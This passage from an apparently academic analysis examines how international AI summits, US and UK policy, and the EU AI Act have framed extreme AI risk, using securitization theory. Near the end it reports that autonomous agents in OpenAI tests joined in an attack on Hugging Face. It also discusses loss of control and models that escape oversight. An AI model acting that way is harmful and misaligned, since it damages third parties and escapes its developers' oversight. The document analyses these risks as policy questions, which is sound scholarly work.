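| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes: "catastrophic" harm and "issues of control" | No thresholds; general support for evaluations and testing tools | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China |
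| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes: help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight | A plan to propose risk thresholds before Paris; work on shared testing guidelines | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and the UK but not China |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | None; a note of earlier voluntary commitments | 61 countries and regional blocs, including China but not the US or the UK |
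| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | None; a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, the UK, China and Russia |

The change in language was abrupt. Only nine months before Paris, the ministers at Seoul had described the dangers more specifically than the governments at Bletchley did, although they preferred "severe" to "catastrophic".

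Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 are on the list of Paris signatories. The six missing are Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several Bletchley countries refused to sign, but a country can be missing from the list for other reasons. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all EU members had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

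The table suggests that declarations get vaguer as more governments sign them, because the signatories have less in common. Caroli thinks the size of the French summit did make consensus much harder. On this view, extreme risk dropped out of the text because sixty governments had to agree on it, not because anyone silenced it.

Extreme risk disappeared as a subject in the Group of Seven (G7) as well as in larger groups, even though the G7, a small club of rich democracies, did not grow. In June 2025 its leaders met in Canada and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that the word "safety" does not appear in it. The leaders worried mainly about the strain on power grids and about some people missing out on the technology. Two years earlier, the same countries had drawn up a code of conduct for AI developers that covered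 testing for biological threats and for models that replicate themselves. Because the G7 works by consensus, a single member's objection can be enough to remove a subject, and the American government had changed in the meantime.

Kraus also reviews a decade of G7 documents and finds that from 2016 to 2018 leaders and ministers were mostly enthusiastic about AI, although they mentioned risks. They began to emphasize risk heavily only in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The G7 statement of 2025 was therefore partly a return to the earlier approach.

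### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The prime minister's spokesman said Britain did not sign the declaration because it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. This is close to a complaint that the declaration left out the dangers of AI.

The American delegation's reasons are known mainly from press reports. Caroli writes that the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, so Washington probably did not want more about it in the statement. Britain's reasons for refusing to sign were roughly the opposite, although the two refusals looked alike in the headlines.

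Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had earlier set three conditions: no mention of existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The final text cites the UN several times and discusses energy and the environment at length, but does not mention existential risk. If the report is right, the French gave way on one of the three conditions and still did not get the American signature. But they may never have intended to mention existential risk, in which case the American condition changed nothing.

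A year later both countries endorsed the Delhi declaration. Britain's 2025 objection applies at least as well to the Delhi text, which contains nothing about national security. Perhaps Britain decided that a declaration with so little content was not worth opposing.

### What became of the Seoul thresholds

The ministers in Seoul planned to identify the point at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could bring a model to that point. Their two examples were the ability to help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They aimed to develop proposals in time for the French summit.

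The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and that countries would work together on the point at which risks become severe.

The companies did a fair amount of what they had promised. Several missed the deadline that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set for publishing safety frameworks, but Google and Meta published theirs shortly before the French summit, and Amazon, Microsoft and xAI did so at about the same time. On 7 February, three days before the summit opened, the British government added more companies to the list of signatories.

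In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the companies' new frameworks and found them uneven. Microsoft had committed to testing models above 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and named a level of autonomy at which it would not release a model. xAI's framework was marked "DRAFT" on every page, and the company admitted that its plans for loss of control were not fully developed. He thought Meta's showed contempt for the whole exercise. Even so, some of these companies were writing about loss of control in the same weeks that governments left it out.

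There is less evidence that governments did their part. Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* proposed modest first steps, beginning with an agreement that the world needs standard thresholds. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* said more bluntly that the summits' credibility depended on fulfilling the safety commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. Neither the Paris statement nor the Delhi declaration contains a threshold, a proposal for one or a new deadline. Twenty-one of the 27 countries that made the plan in Seoul signed the Paris statement, which doesn't mention what happened to that plan. A week later, a commentator in the Taipei Times (2025) was still asking for clearer thresholds.

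Ministers had expressed only an "ambition of developing proposals", so strictly speaking none of them broke a promise. Other people had still relied on that ambition. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that AI summits every six to twelve months would coordinate the new system of frontier testing, but the next two, in Paris and Delhi, did not.

The lapse of the thresholds is stronger evidence of silencing than the omission of any particular word, because the ministers announced no decision that critics could dispute. If they had announced that thresholds were impractical, scientists could have challenged their reasons and voters could have held someone responsible.

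### Testing the label

Extreme risk, meaning mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, only partly meets Hansen's test for silencing, which requires an end to both public debate and public decision-making.

The omissions in Paris and Delhi, the displaced sessions and the lapsed thresholds are considerable evidence for the label.

The Paris statement's references to safety do little to weaken the argument that the summit silenced extreme risk, because they are mostly about the reliability of information or past summits. The International AI Safety Report is a better counterexample, since governments had asked for it, scientists finished it on time, and anyone could read it. However, a report can only inform decisions, and no decision followed in Paris.

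The companies' frameworks are the hardest evidence to interpret because they count both for and against the claim that extreme risk was silenced. Large firms were publishing their plans for dealing with the danger, so it had not disappeared from discussion. But under these frameworks each firm decided for itself how much risk was too much, just as governments stopped trying to answer that question together.

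AI risk remained a public issue, as criticism from outside government showed. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that governments had spent the week doing "nothing".

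Speakers who call a danger science fiction are still mentioning it, so Paris looks less like a case of silence than of what Bourbeau and Vuori call rebuttal. The signatories of the Delhi declaration neither affirmed nor denied that AI could cause a catastrophe. Delhi is therefore the clearer case of silence, although a declaration shows only what governments were willing to sign, not everything they discussed. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) even grouped Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as a summit that had emphasized frontier risks, which suggests how far the standard for such emphasis had moved in a year.

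The label "silencing" thus fits the leaders' programme in Paris and the declarations from Paris, Canada and Delhi, but not AI policy as a whole. Kraus lists work on dangerous models that continued through the first half of 2025, including joint tests by several national safety institutes and an agreement in Singapore on research priorities, though he regards such efforts as increasingly the exception.

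### Who loses when the subject goes unspoken

Hansen asks whether the people affected by a silence can enter the debate at all. In Sierra Leone, they were the women who had fought. Extreme AI risk could affect everybody, but nobody has yet suffered the harm. This makes it hard to prove that anybody lost out in Paris. It probably also makes the subject easier to drop, because there is no group of victims to protest.

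The scientists who speak about the danger lost access to ministers, but they could still publish, travel and hold events. Their loss was much smaller than that of the Sierra Leonean women. Countries without a safety institute may have lost more than the scientists did. Most of the countries that signed in Delhi can't test advanced models themselves, as Britain and the United States can, and a summit was one of the few places where their ministers could ask what the tests had found.

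Defenders of the Paris summit make the serious argument that earlier summits also left subjects out. Bletchley was a small meeting about dangers that mostly worried rich countries. In Paris, governments agreed to create a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. Nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile and India, founded a platform for public-interest AI. The Atlantic Council's *At the Paris AI Action Summit, the Global South rises* described these steps as signs of a growing consensus that the benefits of AI must be shared.

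None of these subjects counts as a replacement in Hansen's sense, because they entered politics as ordinary issues and nobody presented them as threats to survival.

Paris did admit more people and more subjects, but it is less clear that those people got much. Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit* reports that more than 100 civil society groups wanted governments to phase out fossil fuels and keep computing within limits. They got an observatory and a coalition of companies in favour of sustainable AI. A participant in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* concluded that the summit had missed the chance to address the deep inequalities to which AI contributes. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had no reason to exaggerate this, noticed that discussion of present-day harms was also muted.

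The earlier summits were also broader than the reply suggests. The Paris signatories claimed to have discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time", but the ministers in Seoul had already asked developers to consider their energy use, in a document that also covered retraining workers, biological weapons and models that evade oversight. That document is good evidence that governments did not have to drop extreme risk to make room for labour, the environment or poorer countries.

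Ó hÉigeartaigh would rather see a separate process for the most advanced models, with technical and security experts and a few leading states, than a return to summits that cover everything. He thinks that mixing extreme risk with inclusion and economic growth produces weak results on all of them. Campos and Touzet mention a similar proposal for two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for the public interest. If this approach is right, it matters less that a summit of a hundred countries stopped discussing loss of control, provided that governments discuss it somewhere else.

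## Replacement of AI safety by national security threats in US and UK policy

Outside the summits, the American and British governments continued to discuss some of the dangers that the Paris statement left out, but now as matters of national security. This looks like what Hansen calls replacement, though the governments may only have renamed the old dangers. Determining which happened requires comparing what ministers announced with the work their officials stopped, kept and added.

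### What Vance warned against in Paris

JD Vance addressed the summit on 11 February 2025. *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) called the speech his first major policy speech as vice president. In the fifteen and a half minutes of *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he used the word "safety" five times, never for a particular hazard. He told delegates at the start that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and later said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He used the word twice when warning about large companies that ask for safety regulation. Near the end he added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window, but focus matters".

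He was more specific about four other dangers.

| Danger | Referent object | Enemy | Measure proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive regulation | A "transformative industry" and, by the end, the American founders' project | Foreign governments, above all the EU | A light-touch action plan; refusal to accept tighter rules for American companies |
| Incumbents who seek regulation | Start-ups, graduate students and the public | Large technology companies | A "level playing field" and suspicion of the companies' motives |
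| Ideological bias | Citizens' free speech | Governments, businesses and non-profits with "social agendas" | American AI without bias, by means he did not specify |
| Foreign adversaries | The national security of the United States and its partners | Authoritarian regimes, none of them named | Protecting AI and chips from theft; keeping dangerous capabilities from adversaries |

Vance spent more time on regulation than on the other three points in his speech. Most of what he said about it was typical of a trade dispute, such as his complaints that small firms face endless compliance costs under European privacy law and that some simply block European users. But he closed with a story about holding Lafayette's sword, and said that if governments hold AI back, they will alter not only GDP or the stock market but also the future of what Lafayette and the American founders began.

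That is close to claiming that caution threatens survival. But Vance wanted fewer rules, not emergency powers, and a government can repeal rules by ordinary means. His argument that something essential was at stake might count as a securitizing move on the Copenhagen School's more lenient reading, but it does not on the stricter one.

He also argued that the companies demanding regulation most aggressively were very often those that already led the market. Because the heads of three leading companies had signed the extinction statement in 2023, this gave listeners a reason to distrust the warning without considering whether it was true. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, objects to this argument in *Emergency blog post*, which he wrote on his way home from Paris. He shares the worry about industry capture, but points out that company staff continued to raise the alarm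 under the new administration even though they had little to gain from it, and that the international scientific report on AI safety seems well protected from industry influence.

As an example of ideological bias, Vance cited an image generator that drew George Washington as a black man. He called the episode ridiculous and said that people now laugh at it, a tone politicians do not usually use for existential threats. But he went on from this example of censorship at home to censorship abroad, and from there to foreign adversaries.

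In Vance's speech, only the passage on adversaries has every part of a securitizing move. He accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He promised to block them, "full stop", and warned other countries that buying their technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". His references to cheap CCTV and 5G equipment make it fairly clear that he meant China. However, the passage lasted only about a minute and a half and was not among the four main points he had announced. Reading the speech mainly as replacing AI safety with a Chinese threat therefore gives the passage more weight than Vance did.

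Vance's story about the sword probably shows the change better. He described such weapons as dangerous in the wrong hands and as "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. Because a sword does nothing unless somebody picks it up, the comparison covers theft and misuse but not a system escaping its owner's control, a concern the governments at Bletchley had listed.

Supporters welcomed the speech as a break with precaution. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a vision of "permissionless innovation". Brundage, however, thought Vance may have been open to light regulation of the most extreme risks, because those were the only ones he had not played down. Brundage admits that he is reading between the lines. His inference is generous, since Vance may simply have had no policy on the risks he left out.

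### The order that replaced Biden's

Trump revoked executive order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and three weeks before the Paris summit. CounselStack's legal notes list the revocation as item (ggg) in a section of another order. The revocation removed the basis for AI companies' reporting duties, the only 2023 measure that had come close to emergency politics.

On 23 January Trump signed a successor order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. The words "risk" and "threat" do not appear in the order. Trump named no foreign enemy either, although "dominance" implies rivals. The obstacles he had in mind were his predecessor's policies and AI with "engineered social agendas".

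In his order, Trump told three officials, including his national security adviser, to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind the actions that conflicted with the new policy. He also gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The AI Safety Institute survived the review and kept its name until June. The OECD (2026), in its database of AI policies, fairly calls the order a "fundamental reorientation" but goes too far in describing it as revoking everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

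On its own, Trump's January 2025 order is weak evidence that national security threats took the place of AI safety in US policy. The order replaced a mild security measure with an economic and national ambition. The new threats first appeared in Vance's speech and in later policy.

### The British institute changes one word

Three days after Vance spoke, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He did so at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of defence and foreign policy leaders. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's tests concerned dangers to the British public and its way of life, and to the country's "sovereignty and stability". These are the traditional referent objects of national security.

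It is hard to find any work that the institute stopped. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But in the same release, Kyle promised that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle repeated the point in a written statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025). These claims are consistent only if the institute had never made bias a priority. Bias stayed in ordinary politics, under a different office. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that his own department was already handling bias and discrimination, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

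The institute kept its research on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Kyle opened his speech to the conference by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he also said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and had to be avoided "at all costs", which is stronger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

This was easy to miss. The press release lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not loss of control. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would turn from "the risks of AI" to cybersecurity and crime, which the speech contradicts. The first grant programme under the new name, announced in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, offered researchers up to £200,000 for work that included "oversight and control" of highly capable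 systems.

Kyle added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on matters such as AI-generated images of child abuse. He also announced that the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Fraud and child abuse are grave crimes, but they do not threaten a nation's survival, and the police deal with them under ordinary law. In this respect the institute's work became less exceptional under its new name.

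One addition does resemble security politics in the older sense. Kyle told the institute to lead in testing models from every country, and said that Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards, but secrecy limits voters' say over a subject, and the Copenhagen School counts it among the typical drawbacks of securitization.

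### The American institute becomes a centre for standards

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). In remarks reported by CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that officials had long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

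The national security work grew despite that complaint. According to SSTI's summary, CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that might endanger national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also wanted it to assess adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition.

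The old institute had already worked on most of the dangers in this list. Biden's order directed officials to develop ways of testing models for cyber and biological risks, according to NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute. In July 2024 they published draft guidance on misuse that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The institute had also set up a taskforce on national security testing with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency. The taskforce continued under CAISI and, according to NIST, included more than ten agencies by May 2026.

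Observers disagreed about what the US AI Safety Institute's new name meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobby group that favours AI safeguards, described "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) argues that language is never neutral in AI governance. The day after the announcement, Carvao also noted that Lutnick wanted both to uphold national security standards and to stop them from limiting innovators.

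MacKenzie has the better evidence on the testing of weapons risks, but Carvao's reading fits the rest of the mandate. The mandate's list of risks omits loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" gives officials a reason to leave it out, because nobody can demonstrate a future loss of control as they can a cyberattack. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in January 2026 CAISI asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This request made the line between security and loss of control less clear, because a question about agents' security can easily become a question about whether people can control them.

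(NIST has since renamed the body once more, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its tasks are nearly the same.)

### The Action Plan and the move against state laws

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a law firm's summary, counts more than 90 federal actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan repeats all of Vance's themes. The White House told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk. It also wanted to close gaps in chip export controls and have CAISI check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

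But parts of the plan match the concerns officials had in 2023. The White House asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. It called for better screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, as a precaution against home-made pathogens, and recommended a research programme on making models easier to interpret and control. The federal government thus still addressed loss of control, but as an engineering problem. It did not claim that the nation's survival depended on solving the problem, and it imposed no related duties on companies.

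On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He opened it by linking American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains" (quoted in ThreatCluster's *US executive orders*). He described a race with adversaries and argued that a patchwork of state rules could lose it. He directed the attorney general to set up a taskforce to challenge state laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on that list risked losing some federal broadband money.

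The order concerned the states, so it stopped no federal safety work. It left state AI laws in force until a court or Congress decided otherwise. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. The exceptions did not include catastrophic risk, on which California had passed a law three months earlier.

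Of all the American measures, Trump's executive order on state AI laws comes closest to using a threat to get around normal politics. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Trump then pursued much the same aim as the moratorium by executive order, giving national security as one of his reasons. The order still falls short of emergency politics because it relies on lawsuits, funding conditions and draft bills, which are all ordinary instruments. What counts as the danger has changed since 2023, when Biden used a wartime law to find out what AI companies were building. Trump instead cited a race with adversaries as a reason to protect those companies from the states.

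### What the new threats displaced

The word "safety" covered several dangers before 2025, and they did not all fare alike at the two institutes.

| Danger | British institute after February 2025 | American institute after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Kept, with more links to the security services | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Kept in the minister's speech and in research grants | Absent from the task list |
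| Bias and discrimination | Left to the technology ministry | Absent; the White House opposes "ideological bias" instead |
| Fraud and child abuse images | Added | Absent from the task list |
| Rival states' AI | Tests of models from any country | Added, with studies of international competition |

Officials continued to examine the dangers of weapons and cyberattacks under a new name, sometimes in the same taskforce, so "replacement" is the wrong label for these risks. Biden's order had already treated them as matters of national security.

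The term "desecuritization" fits loss of control better in the United States. Presidents and ministers stopped talking about the subject at about the time they began to emphasize adversaries and overregulation. The term does not fit in Britain, where Kyle raised the danger with a security audience in stronger terms than before.

American officials had treated Chinese AI as a threat since at least 2019, and the export controls on chips date from 2022, so Vance's speech in Paris further emphasized an existing threat rather than introducing a new one to replace safety. That threat does not explain why officials dropped safety, just as the new threat under the Bush administration does not explain why officials dropped environmental security. De Wilde observed that people resist one securitizing move by stressing a competing threat, which probably describes Vance's speech better than a simple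 exchange of threats does.

### Whether security can do the work of safety

People who care about catastrophic risk might not mind the shift from "safety" to "security". If officials still test whether models can help with biological weapons, the name hardly matters, and "security" may even be easier to defend politically. Brundage calls security "the new safety" in some respects. He argues that governments have neglected it and need to invest early, because secure chips and data centres take years to build. He also expects support from both US parties, since neither wants China or Russia to steal American AI. Safety had acquired a bad reputation in some circles, and he thought security might have "more staying power".

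Brundage mostly uses "security" in the narrow sense of protecting chips, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. This overlaps with safety, because thieves could strip the safeguards from a stolen model, and Biden's order had made companies report how they guarded against theft. But a perfectly guarded model can still act against its owner's wishes or help legitimate users do harm. Extending his argument to everything safety used to mean requires more evidence. The American taskforce's growth and the British grants provide some, at least for weapons and, in Britain, for control.

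In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argue that national security reasoning makes AI more dangerous. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr asked how much risk a society is willing to bear, and proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people a year. He held that experts should measure risks and that a democratic society should decide which are acceptable. Because Starr developed these ideas during an arms race with the Soviet Union, Khlaaf and Myers West think an arms race is no excuse for doing without such limits.

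Nobody has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organizations have used their own judgment instead, and have cited the race with China to justify rapid adoption, including by the military. They add that these groups have redefined established terms such as "safety case". In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a preset safety limit for a particular use. They object that Google DeepMind uses safety cases to determine the limit itself. General tests of a model's capabilities also provide little evidence of whether it will work reliably in a weapons system.

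They also find it ironic that Vance dismissed hand-wringing about safety in his speech while calling for "reliable power plants", since power plants are reliable because safety engineers spent decades worrying about them. They argue that putting commercial models into military systems also weakens security, because it gives attackers more ways in.

Their argument does not fully support the claim that security concerns displaced a good safety policy. They criticize talk of "existential" risk as much as the arms race, and they fault the capability tests that both institutes ran before they were renamed. They also do not show that anyone lowered a limit for AI in 2025, since by their own account none existed. They compare AI with nuclear power and defence engineering, and their most detailed evidence concerns military use.

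Still, Kyle's Munich speech illustrates their point well. He reported that attackers could get around the safeguards of every model the institute had tested, and then assured companies that the testing was "not a barrier to market access". In most industries that test for safety, a product that fails does not go on sale. But the institute had no power to block a model in 2023 either, so its change of name cannot explain why models that fail its tests can still be released.

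Brundage mostly addresses a different question from Khlaaf and Myers West. He asks which dangers a government will keep paying attention to, and he has been largely right about weapons and cyberattacks. Khlaaf and Myers West ask how much danger is acceptable and who decides. Neither the US nor the UK government has made progress on that, whether it calls the work safety or security. Government attention is still useful without a limit on acceptable danger, because officials who test models may notice when one becomes dangerous, but it does not oblige them to act.

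### A different kind of threat

When one threat replaces another, Hansen asks whether the new one differs in kind. In the American case it does. The threat in the extinction statement was a technology that the signatories were themselves building, not an enemy. In Vance's speech, the referent object is the United States and its partners, and the danger comes from other people: regulators, censors and foreign regimes.

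Her own example of a change in kind, Europe's fear of its violent past, had the opposite effect because it made governments examine their own conduct. American politicians in 2023 had some reason to examine what American companies were doing. By 2025 Vance was directing attention abroad, and he treated most calls for self-examination as self-interested or timid. At Bletchley, China and the United States had both signed a statement that AI might cause catastrophe, which is easier to do when the danger doesn't come from any country's military.

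British policy changed less. Kyle spoke of the "democratic world" keeping its lead, and of people who would use AI against British institutions. But he also said that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from", and told the institute to test models regardless of origin. Its remit therefore still covered models from friendly companies, and the possibility that the danger might come from the models themselves.

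It is less certain that the United States ever fully securitized the new threat. Vance had promised to keep dangerous AI capabilities from adversaries. In December 2025, however, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. These chips are far more powerful than those the export rules had allowed, and the announcement came three days before he signed the order against state laws. The administration used the rivalry with China against regulators at home, but Trump was still willing to bargain over it. Governments do not usually sell such technology to a country they regard as a threat to their survival.

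## Rearticulation of AI danger as ordinary regulation in the EU

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest candidate for what Hansen calls rearticulation, in which a political solution to a danger moves the issue into normal politics. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. These rules are harder to undo than Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked with one signature, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to change them.

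### How the AI Act sorts dangers

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, and modelled it on safety law for products such as toys and lifts. The Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. How strict these duties are depends mostly on what people use an AI system for and how much harm it could do.

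The AI Act bans some practices altogether. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for companies, mentions social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images and, with some exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. High-risk systems, the next category down, include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in medical devices and other products. Before a company sells such a system, it must manage the system's risks, check its data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the requirements. For a third group, companies only have to be open with people, for instance by telling them they are talking to a machine. Most other software, such as spam filters, carries hardly any duties.

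The original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Parliament and the governments added one during the negotiations. As late as November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of these models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise gave all providers basic duties, such as writing technical documentation and respecting copyright, and reserved heavier duties for models with "systemic risk".

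Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission presumes such a risk if training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, and GPT-4 was already well above the EU threshold by Belfield's figure. The Commission can also designate other models. It considers factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of that part of the Act. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider.

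A provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. In the Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, legislators mentioned chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control". Governments had listed largely the same dangers at Bletchley and would list them again in Seoul.

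### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves open how a company should carry out these duties, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes it as a voluntary way to prove compliance, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance with the Act in another way.

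Signatories to the safety and security chapter must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company writes a framework that defines levels of risk, and decides which are acceptable. If it finds a model's risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk or keep the model off the market. It must also report its findings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company has two days to send a first report if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days if there is a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying itself out of the company's control.

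This is close to what companies promised in Seoul, and each company still sets its own thresholds. But the AI Office can now read those thresholds and ask whether the company kept to them, which no public authority could do in 2024.

### The first months of enforcement

Providers of new general-purpose models have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

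The Act's highest fines are for other offences. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine for selling an app that undresses people in photographs at 7% of turnover or €35 million. As a share of turnover, that is more than twice the maximum fine for failing to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Legislators who thought of AI mainly as a threat to human survival would probably have ranked these offences differently.

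The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates them to 24 August, while a law firm's note dates them to 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about model security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions, and that the office opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

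During OpenAI tests in July, more than 700 autonomous agents running on two of the company's models joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported similar incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

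Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said that formal investigations were possible. The Commission had apparently not opened one by then, although news outlets had already referred to an investigation in their October headlines. This response was slow and polite for a case in which hundreds of software agents attacked a company, but it is how a regulator normally treats a firm that may have broken the rules.

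### Why the Act is the strongest candidate for rearticulation

In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen read the full extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament. She then urged legislators to finish the AI Act, which they had been working on for two years, and proposed an international panel of scientists. She offered an ordinary law as a large part of the answer to the warning, where someone trying to securitize AI would have asked for exceptional powers.

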